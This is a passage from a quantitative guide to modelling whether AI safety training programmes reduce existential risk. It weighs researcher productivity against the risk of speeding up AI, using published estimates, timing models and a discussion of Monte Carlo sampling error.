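E is the total work done over the field's whole history, so a headcount can't directly replace it. If a field has grown at a steady rate, its total is roughly its current headcount divided by ln(1 + annual growth rate). At 21% growth a year, that is 5.2 years of work per current member.

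Increasing the 2025 count of about 1,100 people by the same 21% gives roughly 1,300 for 2026. Such counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher. One 2022 count had 93 non-technical researchers until a commenter went through the organisations and arrived at about 55. The estimate for R is 25 points, the median probability that 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting on existential risk gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered all causes, so 25 is probably somewhat high for AI alone.

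| People when AI arrives | Total researcher-years | q at 1% per doubling | q at 5% | q at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,600 | 0.00023 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| 1,300 | 6,800 | 0.00005 | 0.00027 | 0.00056 |
| 3,000 | 16,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 | 0.00024 |

The break-even value in the running example is 0.00025, and five of the nine entries fall below it. At 5% per doubling, a field of 300 gives a value well above break-even, and a field of 3,000 gives less than half of it. Today's headcount gives almost exactly the break-even value, since the programme's 1,000 researcher-years would remove 0.252 points against a harm of 0.25.

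The middle row applies only if advanced AI arrives about now. A modeller who expects it only after the field has passed 3,000 people should use a q even lower than the one in the bottom row. Someone who expects it soon can justify a higher q, since less total work will have been done by then.

### When extra people cannot replace time

All of these methods treat researcher-years as interchangeable. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this assumption is badly wrong for alignment. In his toy model with 25-year problems, mentioned earlier, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are made up of four problems that each take 25 consecutive years.

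Soares expects that many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems at once, but that developing a theory of how minds work is more likely to take years of sequential work, because each concept builds on earlier ones. In the worst case, progress has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

In Soares's example, 184 people need 25 years to finish the 1,000 person-years of work, and adding another person doesn't shorten that. If advanced AI is 26 years away, the field finishes with a year to spare. If AI comes two years sooner, the field has done only 996 person-years when it arrives, and fails. A programme that added 1,000 researcher-years but brought AI two years closer would therefore make this field fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. A simple count would still favour the programme, because 184 people lose only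 368 researcher-years in two years.

Soares also argues that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", because each new one tends to start a separate line of work instead of speeding up an existing one. Good support might make a leader about twice as fast. If every line of work took 30 years, adding more would save no time. Soares grants that real ones differ in length, so extra people help a little. If each line took between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one line would take 30 years on average, the fastest of four would take 24, and the fastest of eight would take just over 22.

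Several replies dispute how much alignment resembles this picture. One commenter observed that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering work is much easier to divide, as the speed of wartime technical progress suggests. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another thought that practical alignment methods, without a full theory, might be good enough for AI at about human level, which could then help with the next generation. If so, the 25-year chunks might never need doing, or AI systems might do them faster.

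Another person replied that prioritising work that must be done in sequence assumes people can identify it in advance, but they may learn which problems matter only by doing work that can be done in parallel. Someone else asked for numbers because they suspected that other effects of safety work, such as those on AI developers' attitudes, are often much larger than its effect on timing.

None of the replies settles what share of the work has to be done in sequence, so a modeller can treat that share as uncertain too. Giving Soares's picture a 30% probability means setting q close to zero in 30% of the draws, which lowers the mean of q by about 30%. That alone wouldn't flip the sign of the running example. But time is worth more in those draws, so they should also have a higher risk per lost year.

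### Setting the range

These disputes suggest an order in which to choose a range for q:

1. Fix the unit. The running example needs points per researcher-year, while many sources give a figure per career or per dollar. Check whether a percentage is relative or absolute, because a 5% cut in a 25-point risk is 1.25 points. Confusing the two makes q four times too high, the whole margin in the example. One reader of a published cost model asked whether its 3% was an absolute cut in risk. It was the chance of success, and the cut came to about 0.6%.
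2. Estimate the next researcher-year. If the only available figure is the field's total effect divided by its headcount, apply a marginal correction or use returns per doubling. Use the size that the field will have when advanced AI arrives.
3. Ask who the added researchers are. By one rule of thumb, Price's law, the square root of the number of people in a field produce half of its work. In a field of 1,300, that is 36 people, each about 35 times as productive as a typical colleague outside the group. For a random recruit the average is the right figure, as the career table's author argued. If a programme never attracts anyone from the top group, its recruits add only about half the average.
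4. Adjust for quality once. In a more realistic version of Soares's example, the 900 person-years take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. That is 20 years of work for each useful one. A figure that comes from dividing the field's total effect by its headcount already includes the unproductive years, so discounting it again would be a mistake. Any remaining adjustment can go into N or q, but not both.

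For the running example, the lowest entry in the doubling table is 0.00002 points, and the linear estimate of 1 point a year from 300 people gave 0.0033. A lognormal with a 90% interval of 0.00003 to 0.003 leaves both values just outside the interval but still gives them some weight. Its median is 0.0003 points and its mean is 0.0008, close to the single value of 0.001 used so far. With the harm held at 0.25 points, the programme's net effect now has a median of +0.05 points and a mean of +0.55, and it has about a 55% chance of being positive.

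## Choosing ranges for time lost and for the risk a lost year adds

So far the running example has used a harm of 0.25 points, which comes from multiplying two invented values, 0.25 years lost and 1 point of risk per lost year. Few people have published estimates of time lost, and those estimates usually concern one company or one worker. Estimates of risk per lost year are more common but differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they refer to different years.

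### From an early product to an early arrival

One of the few numerical estimates of time lost concerns Anthropic, an AI lab with a stated focus on safety. In 2023 a critic guessed that the company's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months over a period of about nine months. The critic saw no other serious rival to OpenAI at the time, and thought OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later if Anthropic had not existed.

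A defender replied that it is a big leap from a product appearing some months early to transformative AI arriving early by the same amount. The critic expected transformative AI to be brought forward by even more than the product was, because an early release attracts money, chips and talent sooner, and AI then speeds up its own development. The defender did not see how, since nearly all of those things would have happened before transformative AI anyway, and moving each of them up by three months would bring transformative AI forward by three months at most.

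The two also disagreed about what limits the field's growth. Perhaps ChatGPT caused so much excitement that money and people came in as fast as they could, in which case an earlier release brings later progress forward by the same amount. Or perhaps investors respond to how capable the best visible system is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered, because GPT-4 would soon have impressed them just as much. The defender guessed that the truth is somewhere in between. If half of the effect lasts, three to five months become about six to eleven weeks.

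This estimate is relevant only if the modeller counts the founding of Anthropic as safety work. For a training programme, one worker is a better starting point than one lab. In the 2022 exchange about buying time, Linch estimated that perhaps 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable. If progress is proportional to their number, the average worker brings advanced AI forward by about 18 minutes per year of work. Another commenter thought that only about 3,000 people were really pushing the frontier, which raises the figure to 2.9 hours.

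A pessimistic assumption is that each researcher-year in the running example speeds up AI as much as a year of average capabilities work. The programme's 1,000 researcher-years would then bring AI forward by 12 days if there are 30,000 capabilities workers, or by four months if there are 3,000. With 3,000 workers, it would take three-quarters of the trainees' work, at the average frontier rate, to reach the example's 0.25 years. Averages can mislead, because most of the time lost may come from the one trainee in a thousand who founds a lab.

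The same disagreement came up again in 2026 in a discussion about capacity-building, the effective altruist term for recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks. One participant argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as its results, capacity-building has probably been strongly net negative. A defender repeated the earlier argument that the world had lost little useful time. He or she expected any future acceleration to be much smaller still, because so much money and interest now comes from people who aren't concerned about catastrophic risk. A third participant found the strongly negative verdict plausible but not obvious, and nobody estimated the lost time in months.

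The third participant suggested a rough test, that programmes do harm if they mainly steer people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI, and do good if they put people where the main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. A modeller can apply this test by checking where a programme's graduates went to work and giving the two kinds of programme different ranges for time lost.

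### Time that comes back

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that some of the lost time is recovered later. He thought it plausible that if AI looks a year more advanced today than it otherwise would, advanced AI arrives only half a year sooner. Investors still need time to scale up spending, chipmakers to improve chips, newcomers to learn the field and companies to build products. Impressive AI speeds up all of this, but by less than a year.

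The world then loses a year now and regains half a year later. Christiano also held that later years are worth more, because people invest more in safety as the danger gets closer and researchers can study systems more like the ones that matter. The harm is

```
harm = years lost now × value of a year now − years regained × value of a later year
```

If one year is lost, half a year is regained, and later years are worth twice as much, the harm is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The arrival date is still half a year earlier, so a model that multiplies time lost by a fixed risk per lost year would give a positive harm when the actual harm is zero.

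Both inputs are very uncertain. The table shows the harm from losing one year now, measured in years at today's value. A negative number means the acceleration helps.

| Share of the year regained | Later years worth the same | Worth 2 times as much | Worth 5 times | Worth 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |

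Christiano thought that work done close to catastrophe is more than ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work, though the average ratio is lower. Even so, he thought that faster AI progress had probably turned from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was harmful but less so than it seemed. He also thought there was a fair chance that this judgment would look wrong in hindsight, if safety work in 2023 proved to have achieved very little compared with later work.

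How much of the lost time is regained depends on the kind of advance. Christiano expected the field to catch up especially quickly on ideas that are fairly obvious and need little preparation, such as having a model reason in writing before it answers. Publishing such an idea early loses little time overall. Advances that draw in new investors may lose more, since investment is one of the slow processes that limit overall progress.

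The best evidence against regained time is thin. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards, which suggests that a year gained is not lost later. The researcher warned that the data were limited, that nobody had done rigorous statistics, and that most of the technologies had been improving exponentially, so the result may not hold for one that is starting to slow down. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right about the direction.

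The critics Christiano was answering had a different objection, which was that large general-purpose language models were not inevitable. They thought the field might have settled on a safer kind of AI if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling. If so, early acceleration changed the kind of AI that was developed as well as the date, and no number of regained months would make up for that.

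Regaining lost time also takes time, so less can be regained when little time remains. In the February 2026 survey mentioned earlier, the median of the 59 attendees' dates for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) was 2033. On that forecast, a year lost at the end of 2026 is one of about seven remaining. Forethought includes a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, which would make the lost year the last one. Slow processes such as chip production would not have time to delay progress, so the regained share should be near zero, and the lost year would be one of the valuable late ones. A range that suited acceleration in 2023 is therefore probably too low for acceleration now.

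### What different people think a year is worth

Estimates of risk per lost year come in several units. Some are relative cuts in risk, some cover several years, and one is per doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of what will become AGI and reaching strong superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A commenter on Soares's argument about sequential research guessed that each doubling of this period is worth on the order of 0.5 to 1% of the future.

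If 1% of the future's value counts as one point, losing one year from a period of L years costs

```
points lost = points per doubling × log2(L ÷ (L − 1))
```

For a ten-year period, the loss is 0.08 to 0.15 points. For a two-year period it is 0.5 to 1 point, because losing one of two years halves the period. One person replied that the period will probably be negative, since people are likely to build superintelligence before they understand its basic parts, and in that case the formula is meaningless.

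| Judgement | As originally stated | Points per year | Which year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptic about pauses | A tiny reduction at most | Close to 0 | Any |
| Doubling the key period | 0.5–1% of the future per doubling | 0.08–0.15 if it lasts ten years, 0.5–1 if two | One year of that period |
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | A 50% risk, removed over 50 years | 1 | An ordinary year |
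| A five-year slowdown | Risk falls by half | 2.5, starting from 25 points | Well-timed years |
| A two-year slowdown if progress is very fast | Risk of AI takeover falls by a third to a half | 5–7.5, starting from 30 points | After AI can automate AI research |
| A one-year pause at AGI | At least a double-digit gain | 10 or more | The last year |

The person who made the last estimate also guessed that a one-year pause at that moment would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If the first year is worth 10 points, the other nine are worth about 1.1 points each. For those later years, the most optimistic view of pauses is therefore quite close to the linear estimate of 1 point for an ordinary year.

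Part of the spread comes from different starting risks. The sceptic put the overall risk from AI at not much more than 10%, so a measure would have to eliminate nearly all of it to remove ten percentage points. If two people agree that a two-year slowdown halves the risk, the one who starts from 30% will estimate a reduction of 7.5 points per year of slowdown, and the one who starts from 10% will estimate 2.5. It is safer to enter the starting risk and the relative cut as separate inputs.

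The sceptic's other reason is that safety research depends on seeing how the technology behaves in use, and a pause would cut off that feedback. This applies more to pauses than to lost time, because if the safety movement had never hastened AI, development would have been slower but would still have produced that feedback. Someone can therefore consistently value a year of ordinary development while thinking a pause is nearly worthless.

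The high estimates have the opposite problem, because they assume a year unlike those that may have been lost through the movement's actions. The advocate of the two-year slowdown estimated that 70% of effort would go to safety during it. Without the slowdown, people might have only a few months for the critical alignment work, with perhaps 7% of effort going to safety. A lost year at 7% would have contained a tenth as much safety work as a year at 70%. If the benefit were proportional to the work, 5 to 7.5 points would shrink to 0.5 to 0.75. Diminishing returns would make the reduction smaller than tenfold, but some reduction is necessary.

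The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also gives special weight to the period around AGI. He assumes that safety progress is rapid at first and soon slows once researchers have the system, because they can then test it and use it in their own work. The table applies the rates from one of his scenarios to a risk of 20 points when the system first becomes available.

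| Period | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| The last year before AGI | 5% | 1 |
| The first 0.3 years with AGI | 70% | 6.1 |
| The following year | 25% | 3.5 |
| The next five years | 5% | 0.5 in the first of them |
| After that | 2% | 0.2 in the first year |

These rates are illustrations, not forecasts, but they quantify the earlier distinction between ordinary years and a rushed release. If publicity brings AGI forward by a year, the loss is 1 point, and the burst of progress still follows. If a race makes a lab skip the first 0.3 years (under four months) of testing, the loss is 6.1 points.

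Founding a new lab can lead to lost time both in ordinary years and in the months just before deployment. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but notes that any such lead is now only a few months. A new competitor close behind shortens the time the leader can pause without being overtaken. A model of the safety movement's part in founding labs should therefore have separate inputs for the two kinds of lost time, each with its own risk per year.

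### How much risk would justify having AI a year sooner

The same discussions often include a different quantity in the same units, which is how much added risk would be acceptable in exchange for having advanced AI one year earlier. When people in a 2025 thread gave figures for existential risk per year of delay, they were answering this moral question.

| Acceptable added risk | Basis |
|---|---|
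| 0.002% | One participant's own values, counting only the deaths that earlier AI could prevent |
| 0.01% | Another participant's guess at what society would endorse |
| 0.1% | The first participant's overall view, including the chance that war or a pandemic worsens the conditions for building AI |
| Closer to 1% than 0.1% | A third participant's reading of common sense |

The answers differ because the participants weigh future generations differently. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects advanced AI to prevent most deaths, might accept up to about a 0.7% risk of extinction to avoid a year's delay. The first participant accepts only 0.002%, about 350 times less, because extinction would also destroy everything that could come later.

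The third participant inferred people's values from their behaviour, noting that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, governments run up debts for later generations to pay, and birth rates are falling. The first participant answered that people also spend little on defeating ageing and care much more about children living full lives. To allow for that preference, this participant halved the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, 0.25%, and again got roughly 0.1%.

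A critic in a related discussion objected that accepting a 1% risk every year means accepting a 63% chance of extinction within a century. This is a fair objection to a permanent policy, but it has less force against someone who would accept that risk once to bring AI forward by one year.

None of these figures is an estimate of r. The careful commenter who wrote "0.002% per year of delay" also believed that a well-timed slowdown could halve the risk. Entering that 0.002 as the risk per lost year makes the harm 500 times smaller than in the running example. A simple check is whether new evidence about alignment would change the number. It would change r, whereas the acceptable risk depends mostly on values and on how much good AI would do.

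A modeller who wants to count the benefits of earlier AI can subtract the acceptable risk, v, from the risk per lost year, r, which makes the harm m × (r − v). In the running example, a v of 0.7 points lowers the harm from 0.25 to 0.075 points, and a v of 0.002 leaves it almost unchanged. The 0.1% figure already includes the danger of war and pandemics, so if r also includes a deduction for those dangers, as in the earlier discussion of u, the model counts them twice.

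### The same facts under different moral views

Bostrom works out the best time to launch superintelligence, considering only people alive today. His basic model gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them more expected years of life at any risk of extinction below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years amounts to about 40 expected years.

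Waiting becomes attractive once safety improves with time. Let c be the risk of catastrophe from launching today and s the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, so that progress of 10% a year gives s = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are D0 = 1 ÷ 40 and D1 = 1 ÷ 1,400. The wait that maximises average remaining life is

```
best wait = ln(c × (D0 + s) ÷ (D0 − D1)) ÷ s
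```

A negative result means launching immediately is best. With a starting risk of 20% and progress that cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. By then, another year of waiting would lower the risk by only about 2 percentage points, and the harm from deaths during that year would equal the benefit.

The moral assumptions can be changed while the starting risk and the rate of safety progress stay the same:

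| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people alive today | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with each later year worth 3% less | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Also, life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 20% |
| Also, extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 18% |
| Life expectancy, with 10% given up for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
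| Existential risk only | 31 years | 0.8% |

The first four rows are Bostrom's. The fifth comes from a reader who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. The reader rebuilt the basic model in code and asked how long people would wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, leaving them 1,008 years instead of 1,120. The reader found that this delayed every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, and that giving up half delayed every launch by at least 28.

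The last row applies a rule from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), under which the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more AI risk than other dangers would add. With the earlier figure of 0.08 points a year for other dangers, the wait is 31 years. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This can happen if safety progress is slower or other dangers are greater.

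Only the last row uses the same measure as the net effect. Bostrom's eight months are therefore not evidence against a high risk per lost year. A year of waiting at the start removes 2 points in his model. One critic complained that the choice of moral view had settled the answer before the modelling began. Bostrom replied that the view is worth working out by itself and may be part of a more plausible one, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth.

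The best wait also depends on factual assumptions such as the death rate. An average of 40 remaining years at a constant death rate means 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual 0.7%. Using 0.7% in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to 12 years. That rate is too low for the long run because today's population will age, so a model with realistic ages should give an answer between eight months and 12 years.

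The reader who rebuilt the model also found a mistake in the published table. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives 31.4 years. Recalculating a few entries before borrowing numbers from any model takes little effort and can catch such mistakes.

Binder also suggests that sharing safety techniques with selfish developers may not always reduce existential risk, because developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole would want. In Bostrom's model, faster safety progress does bring the launch forward. With a starting risk of 50%, raising progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best wait from 9.4 to 3.9 years, but the risk at launch still falls from 19% to 3%, so the techniques help in this case. A modeller who counted the 5.5 years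 as time lost, without also counting the safer launch, would get the sign of the effect wrong.

### How a later arrival could make things worse

Forethought thinks that AI takeover is probably less likely if advanced AI comes later, because society would know more, more people would be working on the problem, and progress at the critical stage would probably be slower. However, today's AI systems may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of human values. A later superintelligence is more likely to be built with some other method.

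The risk of takeover is only part of the comparison, because a world that avoids takeover can still turn out badly. Forethought's two estimators gave probabilities that such a world avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, puts people with good enough values in charge, and then reflects and cooperates well enough to achieve a nearly ideal future. Multiplying the four gives the expected value of the future as a share of the best one possible:

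| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

(Forethought prints 0.14 and 0.043 in the last row, but multiplying its own probabilities gives the values shown here.) Both estimators rate 2035 highest. An early arrival makes it more likely that a very small group seizes control, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, above all China's, more influence. Other catastrophes matter less. The first estimator puts the chance of avoiding them at 97% for the earliest date and 95% for the latest, because a later arrival leaves the world exposed to war and engineered pandemics for longer.

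These differences are large when converted to existential risk. Suppose the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is 75%. The first estimator's value for the surviving future falls by 43% between 2035 and 2045, so the expected loss is 75% of 43%, the same as from about 32 points of existential risk. Spread over ten years, this favours an earlier arrival by about 3 points a year, and the second estimator's figures give nearly the same result. Between 2027 and 2035, the figures instead favour a later arrival, by 3 to 5 points a year. Both effects are larger than most of the estimates for ordinary years in the earlier table.

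There are good reasons not to set r directly from these numbers. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date highest. The estimates also compare different worlds, not the same world with AI moved by a year. If AI arrives in 2045, it probably turned out to be hard to build, and that difficulty is one reason to expect slower progress at the critical stage. Bringing AI forward by a year through publicity does not change how hard it is to build, so some of the difference between the scenarios is not due to lost time. In addition, a future that is worse than it could have been isn't an existential catastrophe unless the loss is permanent and nearly total, so the effect needs its own term or a broader definition of the outcome.

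Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into the military, enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Most of these are side effects of imposing a pause and would not arise if AI came later only because nobody had hastened it, so they give little reason to lower r. One concern that would still apply is that if hardware keeps improving while AI development is held back, the eventual jump may be more sudden and more dangerous. This is much the same mechanism as Christiano's regained time.

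### Ranges for the running example

For time lost, a 90% interval of 0.03 to 0.8 years is defensible. The lower end is about the 12 days that would be lost if the programme's researchers sped up AI as much as average members of a workforce of 30,000. The upper end is roughly twice the highest estimate for Anthropic, to allow for the critic's view that early effects grow. This upper end is very pessimistic for a training programme, but one of its graduates might found a lab. A lognormal distribution with this interval has a median of 0.15 years and a mean of 0.25 years, and the mean matches the single value used so far.

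The example uses 0.1 to 3 points of risk per lost year. The lower end matches the doubling estimate with a ten-year period, and the upper end is slightly above the 2.5 points a year from a five-year slowdown that halves the risk. The median is 0.55 points and the mean is 0.93. The interval gives little probability to the 10 points of a pause at AGI because the years lost to the programme are mostly ordinary ones. If the modeller believes that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2027, an interval of 0.5 to 10 points would suit better.

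If the two inputs are independent, the harm has a median of 0.085 points, a mean of 0.24 and a 90% interval of 0.008 to 0.9. The mean is almost the same as the fixed 0.25 points, but the median is about a third of that value.

Hastening AI could lower the risk, either because enough valuable time is regained later or because a shorter wait avoids other dangers, but these lognormal ranges exclude that possibility. To include it, a modeller can draw the sign separately from the size. If there is a 20% chance that the lost time lowers the risk, and the size has the same distribution either way, the mean harm falls from 0.24 to 0.14 points.

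## Running the simulation and checking for sampling error

With N fixed at 1,000 researcher-years, the ranges chosen so far for q, m and r give the running example a mean net effect of +0.56 points and a 74% chance that the programme lowers the risk. Another modeller would choose different ranges. Putting equally wide ranges around the example's original single values helps show how much width matters by itself.

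### Ten times either way

Each input gets a lognormal distribution with the old single value as its median and a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. In Squiggle the model is:

```
n = 1000
q = 0.0001 to 0.01
m = 0.025 to 2.5
r = 0.1 to 10
benefit = n * q
harm = m * r
net = benefit - harm
mean(net)
1 - cdf(net, 0)
```

The last line gives the probability that the programme helped. This model is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can compare any simulation of it with the right answer.

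Each input has a standard deviation of σ = ln(100) ÷ 3.29 = 1.40 on the logarithmic scale. The net effect is positive when the benefit exceeds the harm, which means the logarithm of benefit ÷ harm is above zero. This logarithm follows a bell curve centred on ln(4) = 1.39, because the median benefit is 1 point and the median harm is 0.25. Three independent inputs contribute to its spread, so its standard deviation is 1.40 × √3 = 2.42. Zero is therefore 0.57 standard deviations below the centre, which gives a 72% probability that the net effect is positive.

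Each mean is again the median × e^(σ²/2), and multiplying independent lognormals adds up their values of σ²:

```
mean benefit = 1 × e^(1.40² ÷ 2) = 2.66 points
mean harm = 0.25 × e^((1.40² + 1.40²) ÷ 2) = 1.77 points
mean net effect = +0.89 points
```

The single values gave +0.75 points, so the ranges seem to have changed little.

### Widening one range

Suppose a second modeller agrees with all of this except the width of the range for r. This modeller keeps the median at 1 point but is less sure of it, and so enters a range of 0.033 to 30 points, a factor of thirty either way. A range this wide has some basis, since published judgements of a lost year run from almost nothing to 10 points or more.

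| | r from 0.1 to 10 | r from 0.033 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the programme helped | 72% | 69% |
| Mean benefit | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Mean harm | 1.77 | 5.65 |
| Mean net effect | +0.89 | −2.98 |

The probability hardly changes, but the mean changes sign. The second modeller has only admitted to knowing less about the effect of hastening AI, without offering any new argument that it is dangerous.

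The formula for the mean explains this. Widening the range raises the σ of r from 1.40 to 2.07. The probability depends on σ through the standard deviation of the logarithm, which rises only from 2.42 to 2.86. The mean depends on e raised to half of σ squared. For r alone, that factor rises from 2.66 to 8.48, so the mean harm more than triples. The new draws spread out equally in both directions on the logarithmic scale, but a draw thirty times below the median lowers the estimate of r by less than 1 point, while a draw thirty times above raises it by 29.

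The sign changes when the 90% interval for r extends to a factor of about 15 on either side of the best guess. Few people could say whether their own interval for such a quantity should extend to a factor of 10 or 15.

Widening the range of q to a factor of thirty either way, with r back at ten, gives the same 69% probability but a mean net effect of +6.7 points. The mean therefore shifts towards whichever side of the subtraction the modeller is less sure about. Even if two modellers agree on every median, one who has thought hard about researcher productivity and only vaguely about timing will tend to get a negative mean, while one with the opposite interests will tend to get a positive mean.

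### Impossible draws

Existential risk cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. The wider range for r made the programme's estimated effect harmful, but 0.8% of the harm draws in that run exceed this limit. These impossible draws account for 54% of the mean harm.

The usual fix is to replace any value above 100 with 100. Capping both the benefit and the harm this way raises the mean net effect from −3.0 to −0.8 points. With the original ranges, the caps have much less effect, raising the mean from +0.9 to +1.0. The sign still depends on the width of r, but it now flips when the range reaches about 20 times either way, instead of 15.

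A cap of 100 is generous, because if the risk without the programme is 25 points, safety work can remove at most 25 and lost time can add at most 75. These tighter caps barely change the means, which are −0.7 points for the wide range and +0.8 for the original one. Some modellers would argue that no training programme could plausibly add more than, say, 30 points. With both terms capped at 30, the mean for the wide range is +0.07, and the break-even cap is about 34. The sign then depends on how plausible the modeller finds the 2.5% of harm draws above 34 points.

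The result also depends on how the model handles impossible draws. Capping treats them as certain catastrophe, while truncation discards them and draws again. For the wide range, truncating both terms at 100 gives a mean of −0.04 points, compared with −0.8 for capping. Capping seems the better choice if a very high r means "this would almost certainly be fatal", and truncation if the high draws are only a by-product of choosing a lognormal. The choice belongs in the write-up because the difference of 0.75 points is as large as the net effect that the example started with.

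### How Rethink Priorities simulates existential risk

Every figure so far came from a formula, so random draws played no part in the disagreement. Larger models can't be calculated this way. The best-documented example is the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model mentioned earlier, which Rethink Priorities published in 2023. It ranks projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy life, or the equivalent, that they save per $1,000. Users can replace every default range with their own, and the tool then draws 150,000 samples of each input.

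The module for existential risk works roughly like this:

1. Draw whether the project has any effect, and if so whether it lowers the risk or backfires.
2. Draw the size of the effect on the yearly risk. It lasts for a few decades at most, so the project never changes the risk permanently.
3. Draw whether a catastrophe happens with and without the project. If the outcome is the same in both cases, record zero.
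4. If the outcomes differ, count the years of human life gained or lost. This depends on how long humanity would survive and how fast its population would grow.

By default, the count stops after 1,000 years and Earth's capacity limits the population. Users can extend the period as far as they like, in which case humanity spreads to other stars at a constant speed in every direction.

For a large AI alignment project costing more than $8 billion, the reported defaults were a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. In 150,000 runs this gives on average:

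| Effect of the project | Probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 145,950 |
| Lowers the risk | 1.89% | 2,835 |
| Raises the risk | 0.81% | 1,215 |

The project changes the risk in only about 4,050 runs, and in most of those it doesn't change the outcome. If a project lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, humanity survives either way in 90% of cases and dies either way in another 9%. One user who ran the default project found that it made no difference in more than 99.6% of simulations, so it changed the outcome in fewer than 600.

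Simulating outcomes adds a lot of noise, which the running example avoids by measuring everything in points of probability. Suppose we kept its original single values but simulated outcomes, so that 1% of draws record a prevented catastrophe (+100 points) and 0.25% a caused one (−100 points). The average would still tend towards +0.75, but with 1,000 draws it would typically be off by 0.35 points, even though the inputs contain no uncertainty. Rethink Priorities accepted this noise because it wanted to show how often a project achieves nothing or does damage, which matters to risk-averse people.

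### Why the average kept changing sign

Rethink Priorities found that, in simulations that assumed a long future, the mean value of existential-risk projects switched between positive and negative across runs of 150,000 samples. The inputs were the same in every run, so the changes were due entirely to sampling error. The mean stabilized only with billions of samples.

A commenter asked whether the model divided by a quantity that could be zero, which was the only cause of unstable signs in the commenter's own simulations. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, answered that the cause was population growth. Small differences in growth produce huge differences over 50,000 years, and with a spread that large, the most extreme draw determines the sign of the average. If a quarter of projects backfire, about a quarter of the runs should have a negative mean.

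The geometry makes this plausible. If humanity spreads outwards at speed v, the volume it has settled by time t grows with (v × t)³. Adding up the population over all years until extinction at time T gives a total proportional to v³ × T⁴. Surviving ten times as long multiplies the value of the future by 10,000, and expanding twice as fast multiplies it by eight. This fits the finding that the time until extinction and the speed of expansion matter most in the model. Shiller's example of a 1% difference in growth seems too small, since 1% more speed adds only about 3% to the total, so the draws must differ by far more than that.

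Dan_Keys, another commenter, pointed out that few draws affect the result. If a project has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, a run of 150,000 draws contains, on average, 1.5 in which it does. 22% of runs would contain none and 33% exactly one. The model also draws the value of the future 150,000 times, but multiplies nearly all of those values by zero.

Together, these two explanations can account for needing billions of samples, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose one draw in 250 changes the outcome, roughly as for the large AI project, and the value of the future is lognormal with a 90% interval from a thousandth of its median to a thousand times its median. Half of the mean value then comes from the highest values, which occur once in 75,000 draws. Since only one draw in 250 changes the outcome, a draw that does so and also has one of these values occurs once in about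 19 million. A run of 150,000 draws has less than a 1% chance of containing even one. Collecting a hundred, which is still few for estimating an average, takes about 1.9 billion draws.

Dan_Keys suggested splitting the model. One simulation, with all 150,000 draws, would estimate only the value of avoiding extinction. A formula or a separate simulation would estimate the project's effect on the probability of extinction. Multiplying the two averages would then give the result. In the toy calculation, this cuts the number of draws needed by a factor of 250.

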